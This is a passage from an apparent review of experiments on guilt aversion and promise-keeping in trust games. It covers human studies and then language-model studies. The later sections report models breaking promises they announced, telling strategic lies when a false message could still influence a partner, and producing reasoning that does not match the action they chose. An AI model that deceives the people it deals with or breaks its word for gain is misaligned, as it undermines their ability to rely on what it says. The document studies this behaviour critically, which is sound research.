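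The same explanation would account for much of the gap between 79 and 33 percent in Charness and Dufwenberg's data. It can't account for Vanberg's gap between 73 and 54 percent, because the trustees in both groups had promised. The two findings are easier to reconcile if Vanberg was partly measuring the effect of contact with the partner. In Tilburg, delivering the trustee's sheet to the trustor raised cooperation from 39 to 59 percent among trustees who had promised and from 11 to 45 percent among those who hadn't. Among the 14 trustees who wrote nothing, 4 of 7 cooperated when the trustor received their sheet and none of 7 when she didn't. These groups are tiny, but a promise can hardly have caused the difference between them.

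### Changing the expectation after the promise

Vanberg's trustees knew that someone else had raised their new partner's expectations. In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2014) argued that such a trustee may not feel responsible for those expectations, and that an experiment should test whether he cares about expectations he raised himself. They therefore left the promise and the partner the same, and changed the partner's expectation later.

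One example is a trustee who promises to ship goods through a canal. After the trustor agrees to the deal, both learn how likely the canal is to be open. If it's unlikely, the trustor stops counting on the goods. Then only the trustee learns that the canal is open. His promise and the cost of keeping it are the same whether the odds were good or bad, but the trustor expects much less if they were bad.

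In the experiment, 280 students in Los Angeles played eight paid rounds. The trustee could send a message, and the trustor then either stayed in or took a safe $2 for each player. A random device then determined whether the trustee could pay her anything. The chance was 5/6 with the reliable device and 1/6 with the unreliable one. A trustee who could pay could keep $14 and give nothing, or give up to $12 in steps of $3, each of which cost him $1. A trustor who was sure the trustee would give $12 if he could would expect an average of $10 with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one.

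Trustees who had made a promise and could pay gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a small but statistically significant difference. When trustees had sent an empty message or none, the device did not significantly affect what they gave. Ederer and Stremitzer concluded that a partner's expectations matter if and only if the trustee's own promise supports them.

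The trustor learned at the end of the round whether the trustee had been able to pay, so a trustee who chose not to pay couldn't blame the device, whether it was reliable or not. This rules out the possibility that trustees gave less with the unreliable device because they could use it as an excuse.

The effect was small compared with the change in expectations. Judging by their guesses, trustees who had promised thought that the trustor expected $7.18 on average with the reliable device and $1.28 with the unreliable one. They paid 60 cents more when the expectation was $5.90 higher, or about ten cents per extra dollar expected. With the unreliable device, they gave five times what they thought the trustor expected. Guilt as the formula defines it can't explain this, because it gives a trustee no reason to exceed the partner's expectation. Most of the money must have come from other motives,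 such as generosity, fairness or the promise itself. Ederer and Stremitzer added a term for altruism to their model to fit the data. They then estimated that slightly more than half of the 104 trustees they could classify were guilt-averse and the rest were not at all.

It's also possible that trustees cared about how much the trustor expected them to give if they were able to pay, rather than about her average earnings. Trustees who had promised guessed that she expected 72 percent of the full amount with the reliable device and 64 percent with the unreliable one, and they actually gave 59 and 54 percent. On this reading, the small drop in payments matches a small drop in what they thought she expected. But the experimenters didn't set this belief directly, so the consensus effect could explain the match.

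Another weakness is that each trustee stated in advance what he would do with either device, so he saw the two cases side by side. Vanberg had avoided asking trustees to plan for both a switch and no switch because he feared the question would suggest that the answers should differ. The same suggestion could easily produce a difference of 60 cents. Attanasi and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Engler and colleagues (2018), who varied the chance that the game would continue after the trustor's move and also found only a small effect of second-order beliefs.

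The evidence that expectations matter after a promise is stronger than the evidence that they matter only after one. A significant effect after promises and a non-significant one without them do not show that the two effects differ. Ederer and Stremitzer report a regression in which expectations interact with promises, but it leaves out expectations on their own, so it can't show whether promising made expectations matter more. The trustees also chose whether to promise, so perhaps those who promised were the ones who already cared about expectations, and promising didn't make them care.

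### Guilt or a dislike of inequality

Two other experiments give conflicting evidence about a third motive, the wish to divide the money fairly. None of the experiments described so far was mainly about this motive.

Attanasi and colleagues had 320 students in Milan play a small trust game. Each player got €1 if the trustor ended the partnership. If she continued it, the trustee could share €4 equally or take it all. In the main treatment, with 160 students, the trustor saw her partner's answers to the payback questionnaire, and he knew it. A second treatment, with 80 students, kept the answers private, and a third, also with 80, had no questionnaire.

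A trustee who cares only about the final amounts of money should make the same choice whether or not the trustor has read his questionnaire answers. A guilt-averse trustee should share more when the trustor has read them, because a trustor who can see that he is guilt-averse will expect more of him. The results roughly fit these predictions. Trustees whose answers showed more guilt aversion shared more often in both questionnaire treatments. The strongly guilt-averse ones also shared more when the trustor had seen their answers, which a preference over amounts of money alone can't explain.

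But a trustee whose partner has read "I would pay you back" has come close to making a promise. He may share to live up to what he wrote rather than to what she expects. The disclosure therefore makes it hard again to separate commitment from expectation, even though the experiment includes no explicit promises.

In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) varied the trustor's stakes because this should push guilt-averse and inequality-averse trustees in opposite directions. He restated the predictions of guilt aversion so that he could test them without measuring second-order beliefs. With 128 participants, raising the trustor's stakes cut trustee cooperation from 44.1 to 20.3 percent and trustor cooperation from 34.4 to 14.1 percent. Inequality aversion predicts the fall among trustees, whereas guilt aversion predicts a rise.

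The effect is large enough to make fairness hard to ignore as a motive in trust games. It is less decisive as evidence against guilt, because the players' beliefs fell along with their cooperation. Guilt-averse trustees would also have cooperated less if they thought that trustors now expected less of them. The prediction that they would cooperate more depends on players reasoning about each other as the theory says they should.

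Trustees may not infer a trustor's expectations from how much the trustor gave up to enter the game. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, trustees should have attributed higher expectations to a trustor who gave up $7 than to one who gave up $5. Their guesses about the trustor's expectations were instead slightly lower in the $7 version without messages and clearly lower in the $7 version with messages. Trustees also cooperated less in the $7 version, with or without messages.

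### How the results may fit together

Ederer and Stremitzer's proposal, that a trustee may care about the trustor's expectations mainly when his own promise created them, accounts for more of these findings than any other. The trustees in the experiments by Ellingsen and colleagues had promised nothing, and their partners' expectations had no visible effect on them. Vanberg's switched trustees had made promises, but to someone else, and they ignored the expectations that a stranger had raised in their new partners. In Santa Barbara, messages from the trustors seem to have changed what trustees thought was expected of them but not what they did.

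The evidence suggests that guilt aversion operates mainly after a promise, but it doesn't show that it operates only then. Attanasi and colleagues found signs of it in a game without promises. Since the effect after a promise was only ten cents per dollar, there could also be a smaller effect without one that these experiments would have missed. Even after a promise, expectations seem to have less influence than the promise itself. Vanberg's trustees were 19 percentage points more likely to cooperate when they faced the person they had promised than when they faced a stranger with similar expectations, whereas Ederer and Stremitzer's change of device raised payments by 5 percent of the maximum. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and Vanberg's may include the effect of having talked to the partner.

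None of these experiments randomly assigned both who had promised and what the partner expected. Ederer and Stremitzer showed that the expectation can be varied. The promise is harder to vary, because a person who writes "I will cooperate" on the experimenter's orders has arguably not made a promise. The Tilburg control treatment, which removed the chance to promise, came closest, and it is also the one that showed no effect of promises. With a language model, an experimenter can vary both by editing the transcript.

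## What language models do in trust games

Researchers can edit what a trustee reads but have rarely done so. In most trust-game studies, the language model plays the trustor, and researchers measure how much it sends. That amount depends on the return it expects, the risk it will accept and the weight it gives the other player's payoff. To look for guilt aversion, researchers need to measure how much a trustee returns after a partner has taken the risk and may be counting on getting something back.

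The most direct test of guilt aversion would randomly vary the trustor's expectation, tell the model trustee what it is, and measure how much the model returns. Searches up to October 2026, using terms such as "guilt aversion", "second-order belief", "partner expects" and "disappoint", found no such experiment on language models, though one may exist under another description. The studies they did find show how models react to probabilities, past records, assigned goals and descriptions of the other player. Any of these reactions could be mistaken for guilt aversion or could hide it.

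### How much models send

Xie and colleagues told some of the models playing the trustor the probability, p, that the trustee would reciprocate. Each player gets $10 if the trustor declines to trust. If she trusts and the trustee reciprocates, each gets $15. If he doesn't, she gets $8 and he gets $22. A trustor who wants only money should trust when p is above about 29 percent, because her expected payoff, 8 + 7p, is then more than $10. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, trusted more often as p rose, and GPT-4's responses were closest to those of people. Vicuna-13b, a smaller open model, showed no similar trend.

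The probability p sets the trustor's first-order belief. A test of guilt aversion must instead tell the trustee, as a number, what the trustor expects him to do. Even as trustors, the models may have trusted more at higher p only because a larger number appeared next to the word "trust", so the rising trend doesn't show that they weighed p against the payoffs. Raising the $8 payoff to $9 would help distinguish these explanations. It would lower the threshold to about 17 percent, so a model that weighs p against the payoffs should start trusting at lower values of p.

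Xie and colleagues also compared the $10 trust game with a version in which the trustee could not return anything. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 when a return was possible and $6.30 when it wasn't. In the human experiment they used for comparison, people sent $6.00 and $3.60. GPT-4's difference was a quarter of the human one, though Xie and colleagues count it as human-like anticipation of a return. Because GPT-4 sent most of its money even when it could get nothing back, its transfers are a poor measure of what it expected from the trustee.

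In another pair of games, the chance of success was 46 percent in both, but it depended on another player in one and on a gamble in the other. GPT-4 took the risk in 72 percent of cases with a player and 21 percent with a gamble. People also took the risk more often with a player, at 54 percent compared with 29 percent. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to a preference for trusting people over relying on chance. The wording may also affect a model's choice, since "trusting" someone sounds more admirable than "gambling".

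*Social Priors* (2026) compares prosocial and antisocial versions of models in the $10 game. When asked in a separate call how much they expected back if they sent everything, the prosocial versions gave higher amounts. They also sent more to strangers. After a record of ten exchanges with good returns, the antisocial versions sent $7.30 to a person they knew nothing else about, but only $3.70 to a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial versions sent about $8.60 to either. In a similar control, where a random device had produced the returns, the two versions sent almost the same amount, $8.90 and $9.00. The difference therefore depended on who controlled the return and didn't reflect a general reluctance to part with money.

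The models' reactions to bad records are harder to explain. After three exchanges in which the partner had returned little, both the prosocial and antisocial versions sent nothing. After ten, the antisocial versions still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial ones sent $4.30. A trustor learning from the record should not have become more trusting as the bad evidence accumulated.

A model's assigned goal can matter even more than its partner's record. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models play ten rounds as trustors against a program that always returned none, half or all of the tripled money. The prompt described the model as a "helpful", "profit-maximizing" or "risk-seeking" assistant. Li and colleagues reported each model's earnings as a fraction of the most it could have earned, and since the program's returns were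 fixed, these fractions also reveal roughly how much the model sent per round:

| Model and assigned goal | Program returns nothing | Program returns half | Program returns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, profit-maximizing | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| o3-mini, helpful | $0.80 | $9.40 | $9.40 |
| o3-mini, risk-seeking | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1, profit-maximizing | $0.70 | $7.00 | $6.30 |
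| DeepSeek-R1, helpful | $0.80 | $9.10 | $8.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, risk-seeking | $4.30 | $9.70 | $9.70 |

When its goal was to maximize profit, o3-mini sent almost nothing, even to a partner who would have given back three dollars for every dollar sent. When its goal was to seek risk, it sent everything, round after round, to a partner who never returned anything. DeepSeek-R1 sent much less to a partner who returned nothing than to one who returned money, both under these two goals and as a helpful assistant, whereas o3-mini did so only as a helpful assistant. A model that follows a goal set in its prompt isn't necessarily reacting to surface features. But a trustee with an equally forceful goal might not respond to its partner's expectations, even if it would have done so without that goal.

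The models' written reasoning suggests why the profit-maximizing versions behaved so differently. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini treated the game as a single round and concluded that the other player would keep everything. In a later round, o3-mini decided against sending money partly because none had been sent or returned so far, although a partner who has received nothing has nothing to return. DeepSeek-R1 considered testing the partner with a small amount first. It also calculated that sending money is profitable if the partner returns more than a third of the tripled amount, and recalled that people in published experiments often do.

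Li and colleagues see early signs here of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. The evidence for that is thin, because a trustor can do well against this program by noticing how much came back last time, without attributing any thoughts to it. The prompt was also confusingly worded. It specified repeated exchanges with the same receiver but described that receiver as someone "to whom you are randomly matched", and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes inferred that it would face a new person each round.

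Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, used a wider range of decisions. They combined 12 templates with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000 to make 36 investment prompts, which they gave to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. The model always acted as the trustor. Its score was the share of the budget it invested or, in games with two options, whether it chose the cooperative one. Without any earlier conversation, Gemini's average score fell from 58 percent at the smallest budget to 33 percent at the largest, and GPT-4o's fell from 79 to 71 percent. DeepSeek averaged 75 percent at both.

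Buyl and colleagues then tried to build trust through small talk between two copies of a model, friendly conversations written in advance, or instructions describing a close relationship. These methods mostly raised Gemini's investments, made little difference to GPT-4o's, and lowered DeepSeek's at the higher budgets.

The averages combine very different decisions. In one template, a project multiplies the two players' total investment by five and splits the result equally, so each player gets back $2.50 for every dollar they invest, whatever the other does. A purely selfish player would invest everything without trusting anyone. In three other templates, the partner promises to repay the full amount with 10 percent interest after a week, a month or a year. In two more, the partner can return up to two or five times the money but makes no promise. Comparing these groups wouldn't isolate the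 effect of the promise, because the possible returns also differ. And because the partner makes the promise, sending money can show that a model relies on someone else's promise, but not that it would keep its own.

Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a questionnaire about how much they trusted their partner. The methods that raised reported trust often failed to raise investments, and the correlations between the two measures ranged from weak to strongly negative. Experimenters therefore have to give a model a decision about money to find out what it will do with money.

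### Feeding a model's forecasts back to it

A model may also have assumptions about trustees in general before it learns about a particular partner. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) measured these assumptions by repeatedly asking models to forecast what a trustee would return, using each forecast to generate the evidence for the next one.

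The procedure starts from an arbitrary share, such as 90 percent. A program makes up five past games in which trustors sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so the trustees received $75 in total after tripling. Each of those dollars has a 90 percent chance of going back to the trustor. The model reads the five results and predicts what share a new trustee will return. If it predicts 80 percent, the program replaces the old games with five new ones made up using 80 percent, and the model predicts again. Yan and colleagues did this 30 times in each chain and ran 30 chains from each of nine starting shares between 10 and 90 percent, or 270 chains per model.

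The starting share gradually stops mattering because each forecast combines the five games with what the model already assumed. Suppose a model assumes that trustees return 40 percent, and gives this assumption as much weight as evidence about $25. After it reads about $75 in the made-up games, its forecast will be one quarter assumption and three quarters evidence. Chains that start at 90 percent will average 77.5 percent after one forecast, about 68 after two, and 61 after three. After 20 forecasts, the average will be within a fifth of a percentage point of 40. Individual chains keep moving up and down because the made-up games are random. Yan and colleagues treat the distribution of answers, once it stops changing, as the model's prior, its belief before it sees evidence.

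The method is better at finding the average of this prior than its spread. Yan and colleagues treat each forecast as the model's best single estimate. A chain of such estimates has the right average but too little variation. In the example above, its answers would be only about two thirds as spread out as the prior. The chain would reproduce the whole prior if the model instead drew each forecast at random from its updated beliefs.

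Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026 and compared them with a meta-analysis of human trust games, in which trustees returned an average of 37.2 percent of what they received. At that rate, a trustor gets back about $1.12 for every dollar sent. GPT-4.1's distribution was closest to the human one. The newer GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast forecast lower returns than people make. The forecasts from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B formed two peaks.

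These are forecasts about other players. The prompt asked the model to imagine being a behavioral economist and predict what "player B" would return, so the model had no money at stake and nobody was relying on it. A trustor could use such a forecast as her first-order belief, but a trustee could use it to guess what she expects only if he assumes she makes the same forecast, an assumption the procedure doesn't test.

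In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues replaced the neutral description of the trustor with a persona, such as a doctor, an AI or a public figure. GPT-4.1's average forecast of the share returned then varied from 29.8 to 44.7 percent. To explain the variation, they described four imaginary trustors who were either high or low in warmth (good intentions) and in competence, and fitted this equation:

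share returned = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086(W × C)

W and C are 1 for high warmth and high competence and 0 for low. The equation predicts that a trustor who is neither warm nor competent gets back about 18 percent. Competence alone raises this to 20 percent, warmth alone to about 35 percent, and both together to about 45 percent. Yan and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to rate the real personas on both qualities. It gave Elon Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, which gives a predicted return of about 30 percent. Mahatma Gandhi's ratings were 0.95 and 0.90, which gives about 43 percent. Across all the personas, the equation explained 81 percent of the variation in the average forecasts.

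Yan and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect whom people trust, for instance Malala Yousafzai more than Mark Zuckerberg. But the personas in this experiment were trustors, so the forecasts concern how well others would repay them, not how well they would repay others. GPT-4.1 may predict that people are more generous to someone kind, that they want a kind person's good opinion, or that they hate to let a kind person down. Only the last is guilt aversion, which also requires the trustee to think that the kind person expects a good return. The experiment changed who the trustor was but did not measure or set what she expected, and a warm trustor might well expect less than a cold one because she sent the money as a gift.

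### What models return

Yan and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 one past game instead of five, then had it play the trustee and choose how much to return. They tried to predict its choices by combining that game with different priors. The prior from GPT-4.1's own forecasts did best, with a correlation of 0.82 between predicted and actual returns, but the human prior did almost as well. Even a prior that treated every possible share as equally likely reached 0.79. Its predictions vary only with the past game, so GPT-4.1 seems to have followed that game closely.

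This is the closest these studies come to showing a model trustee information about expectations, and it is ambiguous in the same way as the report of past play that Berg and colleagues gave their human players. The model may also simply be copying the past return. The consensus effect would also produce the slightly better fit of GPT-4.1's own prior.

An early comparison tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in both roles. With a neutral or unselfish persona, ChatGPT-4 trusted more and returned more than people did, while all three models fell below the human level with selfish personas. The models' reactions to their partner's actions and to rule changes appeared more random than stable. These models are long out of date, but the problem applies to any test of guilt aversion. If a trustee's response to its partner's actions changes unpredictably from run to run, a few runs aren't enough to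 tell whether it responds to its partner's expectations.

Returns have been steadier in repeated games. Xie and colleagues ran 16 pairs of GPT-4 players and found that in 14 of them, the trustee returned a roughly constant share until the last round. The same was true of only 9 of 16 pairs of GPT-3.5 players. A trustee that always returns half may be following a rule, but it could also be guilt-averse, since its partner will expect half after a few rounds, or selfish and trying to keep the transfers coming.

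*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a simulation in which the amounts sent and returned both rose over seven rounds, and describes this as a gradual build-up of trust. But larger transfers gave the trustees more to return, so the amounts returned would have risen even if the trustees had always returned the same share.

In single-round games, the prospect of future transfers can't influence choices. In the trust game in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), the model plays both roles, choosing whether to invest and, as trustee, whether to return money or keep it all. The researchers use such choices to distinguish self-interest from social and moral preferences. A decision to return money could come from any of several unselfish motives, including guilt aversion.

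*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) and *BehaviorBench* (2026) use the same trustee prompt for a standard version of the game. The model is a "Banker", and an "Investor" with $100 has invested $50, which has grown to $150. The model must state how much of the $150 it will return. It is told that it may return nothing or everything, but not what the Investor expects.

The Banker has two natural choices. Returning $50 repays the investment and leaves both players with $100, if the Banker started with nothing. Returning $75 splits the $150 in half. A Banker who wants equal final amounts would return $50, and so would a guilt-averse Banker who thinks the Investor expects only her money back. If the guilt-averse Banker thinks she expects half of the proceeds, he may return $75, as would someone whose rule is to split the available money evenly.

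The prompt also states that "the goal for each player is to earn more". A Banker that reads this as an instruction has a reason to keep everything, just as the profit-maximizing goal gave o3-mini a reason to send nothing. But the Banker can also use it to infer what the Investor expects. If she invested to earn more, she must expect at least $50 back, which gives a guilt-averse Banker a reason to return something. The sentence could therefore make one model return less and another return more.

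## Whether models keep promises

Researchers have studied promises in language models more often than expectations. They usually have a model announce what it will do in a group game, then count how often it does something else. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six such games and found that the models departed from their announcements in 56.6 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that models easily break public promises for self-interest. But the models hadn't written the announcements, and the prompt told them to maximize their payout, so the result may reflect instruction-following more than how models treat promises.

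### How the announcement game works

In each game, all players first announce an action in public, and then each chooses an action in private. Only the choices affect the payoffs. The experimenters wrote every announcement, including the model's own. In the prompt, they gave the model the rules, the action it had "publicly announced" and the other players' announcements, and asked for its actual choice with brief reasoning. Shi and colleagues call any choice that differs from the announcement a lie.

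In one of the games, three players fish in a lake. Each can catch from 0 to 5 fish and keeps the catch, but if the total is more than 9, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Suppose the model has announced 2 fish and the other two players have announced 4 each. If the others do as they announced, the model's options are:

| Model catches | Total catch | Model gets | Each other player gets | Kind of deviation |
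|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | Altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 | Win-win |
| 2, as announced | 10 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

A win-win deviation raises the model's payoff without harming the group, while a selfish one raises it at the group's expense. The other two kinds are altruistic deviations, which help the group but not the model, and sabotaging ones, which help neither.

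In this example, if the player keeps the announcement and catches 2 fish, the lake collapses and everyone is worse off. A guilt-averse player has no reason to keep it, because partners who believed all three announcements already expect the collapse. Catching 1 fish leaves each of them with 4 more than they expected. A player with a strong enough aversion to lying itself would still catch 2.

Other deviations look more like betrayal. In the public goods game, each of three players has 5 tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. If all three announce 5 and contribute 5, each ends up with 7.5. A model that announces 5 but keeps its tokens gets 10 and leaves the others with 5 each. If they were counting on its announcement, each gets 2.5 less than they expected. A player who feels guilty about both shortfalls would therefore contribute if its guilt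 sensitivity, γ, is above 0.5, as would a player whose fixed cost of lying is above 2.5.

The experiment can't separate these two motives, because the experimenters never told the model what the others expected it to do and didn't vary those expectations separately from the announcement.

### What counts as a high rate

Shi and colleagues gave each model each situation five times and took the most common answer as its decision. Groups had three, four or five players. Decisions differed from the announcement 29.4 percent of the time for Qwen3-30B, the lowest share, and 68.2 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, the highest.

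For comparison with these rates, a player that never read its own announcement would deviate from it 50 percent of the time in the three games with two options, 83 percent in the three games with six options and 67 percent overall. The experiment combined each announcement the model could have made with the same set of announcements by the others, so such a player would match its own announcement only by coincidence. This holds whether the player is selfish, generous or choosing at random.

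The table compares this baseline with five of the models, using averages calculated from the rates that Shi and colleagues report for each game:

| Player | Two-option games | Six-option games | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own announcement | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 82% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% | 81% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 51% | 57% |
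| Qwen3-30B | 44% | 15% | 29% |

GPT-5-mini broke its promises as often as one would expect if the experimenters had left out the line about its announcement, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash came close. The line seems to have had little influence on these models, so their high rates of promise-breaking don't show that they considered keeping a promise and then gave in to temptation.

The announcement influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B, but not in a consistent direction. In the public goods game, Qwen3-30B always contributed the amount it had announced. In the El Farol game, where going to a bar is the better choice only if fewer than half of the players go, it did the opposite of its announcement in at least three quarters of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed every announcement in the El Farol game with three or four players, and half of these reversals left it worse off. A general rule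 of keeping promises would not predict either model's reversals. Qwen3-30B's consistency in the public goods game may also be transcript conditioning, since the announced number was in the prompt and the model could have copied it. To test this, a control condition could attribute the same number to a player in a different group.

### Whether models avoid harmful lies

Because some games offer more chances for harmful deviations, Shi and colleagues also calculated how often models took each kind of opportunity when it existed. The rate was 72.9 percent for win-win deviations, 38.4 percent for selfish ones, 27.7 percent for altruistic ones and 19.3 percent for sabotaging ones. They infer that most models are more willing to take a win-win opportunity than to profit at others' expense.

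If this were right, it would be evidence that a fixed aversion to lying isn't the only restraint, because that aversion would be equally strong whether or not the lie hurt anyone. Guilt aversion, generosity and concern for the group could all produce the gap.

However, the 38.4 percent average includes cases in which even a player who wants only money would decline the selfish option. In the weakest-link game, each player gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. Suppose a model has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort announced by the others is 2. The model would lose $4 by keeping its word. Lowering its effort to 1 would earn it $1 but reduce the group's minimum, so this counts as a selfish opportunity. Lowering its effort to 2 would earn it $2 and harm nobody. A player who wants only money would therefore choose 2, which counts as passing up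 the selfish opportunity.

The public goods game and the diner's dilemma allow a fairer comparison, because every profitable deviation in them harms the group. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Judging by the rates for individual games, models took about two thirds of the selfish opportunities in the public goods game and three quarters in the diner's dilemma. These rates are close to the 72.9 percent for win-win deviations, so models don't seem to have held back much when the only profitable lie was harmful.

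Individual models again differed widely from the average. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took every selfish opportunity in both games. Llama-3.3-70B did not do what it announced in about 60 percent of cases in the diner's dilemma, but mostly because it ordered the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one. It also usually ordered the cheap dish after announcing the cheap one, so it behaved like an unconditionally generous player despite having one of the highest "lying" rates in that game.

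### Whether models notice that they are breaking their word

Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the reasoning doesn't mention the announcement, 3 means it acknowledges a change in neutral terms, and 5 means it discusses strategy, for example by noting that nobody will see the choice. Half of the ratings (10,132) were 1, and 16 percent were 4 or 5. Shi and colleagues conclude that in most cases models break promises because they pursue the payoff without reflection, and that deliberate deception is less common.

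This conclusion describes some models much better than others. More than 80 percent of the broken announcements by GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano scored 1, compared with 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 percent for Qwen3-235B. The two small GPT-5 models produced 45 percent of all scores of 1. Only three of the nine models failed to mention their announcement in most of the cases where they broke it.

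Reasoning that doesn't mention the announcement is also weak evidence that a model overlooked it, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning. The written reasoning doesn't always match the recorded choice either. In one example from the study, Qwen3-30B had announced 0 fish. Its reasoning supports keeping this commitment and concludes that 0 is the best choice, but the recorded catch is 5.

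GPT-5-mini rarely mentioned its announcements and deviated from them as often as a player who ignored them would, so it probably didn't treat them as relevant. In that case, its choices can't show how it would act if it recognized that it had made a promise or that somebody was relying on it.

### The instruction to maximize the payout

The rules of each game included the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", and the prompt also told the model to maximize its outcome. A player with this goal has no reason to care about disappointing its partners or breaking its word, which amounts to setting γ to zero in the guilt formula. Shi and colleagues didn't test the models without these instructions, so they can't say how many announcements the models would have broken otherwise.

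An earlier experiment shows how much such instructions can matter. In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had 1,152 people play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, most with a language model and the rest with each other. The players exchanged messages before choosing. The researchers told some models to care about the other player's feelings and payoff, others to maximize their own payoff and ignore the other player, and a third group to value fairness but put their own interests slightly first.

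All three versions said they intended to cooperate in at least 99 percent of cases, compared with 83.3 percent for people. Agreements to cooperate were common in every condition, and most common with the fair models, at 87.5 percent of games. Whether the models kept these agreements depended on their instructions. The cooperative models consistently kept them, the fair ones occasionally broke them, and the selfish ones often did. If the cooperative models broke none, the effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report imply that the fair models broke about one agreement in ten and the selfish ones about seven in ten.

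Since the promises were almost identical, the differences must come from the instructions. A cooperative model that keeps every agreement and a selfish model that breaks most of them may both be following their instructions, so neither record is evidence of guilt or of a norm of keeping promises. Human experts who read the fair models' reasoning attributed most of those models' broken agreements to a dislike of unequal outcomes or of risk. A player with either motive defects because its partner might, not because of what the partner expects from it.

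People broke agreements with all three kinds of model more often than agreements with other people. Of the three, they kept agreements most often with the fair models, and they cooperated with those models about as much as with other people.

A moral setting might counteract the instruction to maximize. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) placed models in prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games where the moral choice conflicted with the profitable one. Models differed widely in how often they acted morally, and their behavior also depended on the game, the moral framing and what the opponent did. These results are evidence about whether a moral cue can trigger a norm, but not specifically about promises or the partner's expectations.

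### Assigned promises and self-made ones

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. They argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. But in Vanberg's partner-switching experiment, people were more likely to keep their own promises than promises someone else had made. A model that breaks an assigned promise might therefore still keep its own.

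The words of a promise may matter less than the decision to send it. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) ran Charness and Dufwenberg's game online with 1,082 people. Some trustees could write a message, and others could either write one or pick one of five promises written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's output had identified not cooperating as the better choice for a trustee, but it still produced persuasive promises to cooperate when asked.

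Trustees kept 78 percent of the promises they picked from ChatGPT's list, while trustees without the list kept 79 percent of the promises they wrote. The list also raised the share of trustees who made a promise from 56 to 82 percent. Overall cooperation was 46 percent without messages, 66 percent with free messages and 76 percent when ChatGPT's promises were also available. Bogliacino and colleagues attribute only about 4 points of the last increase to more frequent promising.

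The equal rates fit both guilt aversion and promise-keeping for its own sake. In both conditions, the trustees who promised had chosen to do so, and they thought their partners expected about the same amount of cooperation (61 and 63 percent). The models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, however, did not write or choose their announcements. Many of the announcements, such as an intention to order the expensive dish, were also ones a player would be unlikely to make as a promise.

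Promises a model writes itself differ from inserted ones because the model chooses when to make them, even if it can't tell the two apart. It might promise only when it plans to cooperate, which would raise the rate of kept promises, or promise in order to mislead, which would lower it. To find out, researchers have to let models write their own messages.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested 18 models. In the standard set-up, the model chose an action, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last. Because the model had already chosen, a false message misreported a decision rather than breaking a promise. Eleven models misreported more often when the message could still affect the other player's choice than when the other player had already chosen. This is consistent with strategic lying, but it doesn't separate guilt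 from a fixed aversion to lying, because a lie told after the other player has chosen offers no gain to weigh against either.

A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced false messages in 8 of the 18 models. It eliminated them in GPT-4 Turbo, while Llama 3 70B kept lying at a fairly high rate. The reminder gave no information about what the other player expected, so its effect is better evidence for a norm triggered by a cue, or for obedience to a hint in the prompt, than for guilt.

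In *When Agents Lie*, a follow-up to the announcement study, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick write their own announcements. The models played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round they made a private plan, announced an action and then chose one. The first round is the cleanest test because the players have no history to react to. Claude broke all of its first-round announcements in the diner's dilemma, and both Claude and GPT-5.2 broke at least 97 percent of theirs in the public goods game. The prediction that models would also break announcements they wrote themselves was therefore correct in these games.

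Over all ten rounds, the share of announcements that models broke ranged from zero for Claude in the weakest-link game to 98.6 percent for Llama in the El Farol game. Claude's perfect record isn't strong evidence of a promise-keeping norm, because once everyone in the weakest-link game has announced the same effort, keeping to it also gives the highest payoff. In the diner's dilemma, Llama broke 98.4 percent of its announcements, mainly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. As a result, Llama players averaged a payoff of 2.99 per round, while GPT-5.2 players, who all ordered the expensive dish, got 2.00.

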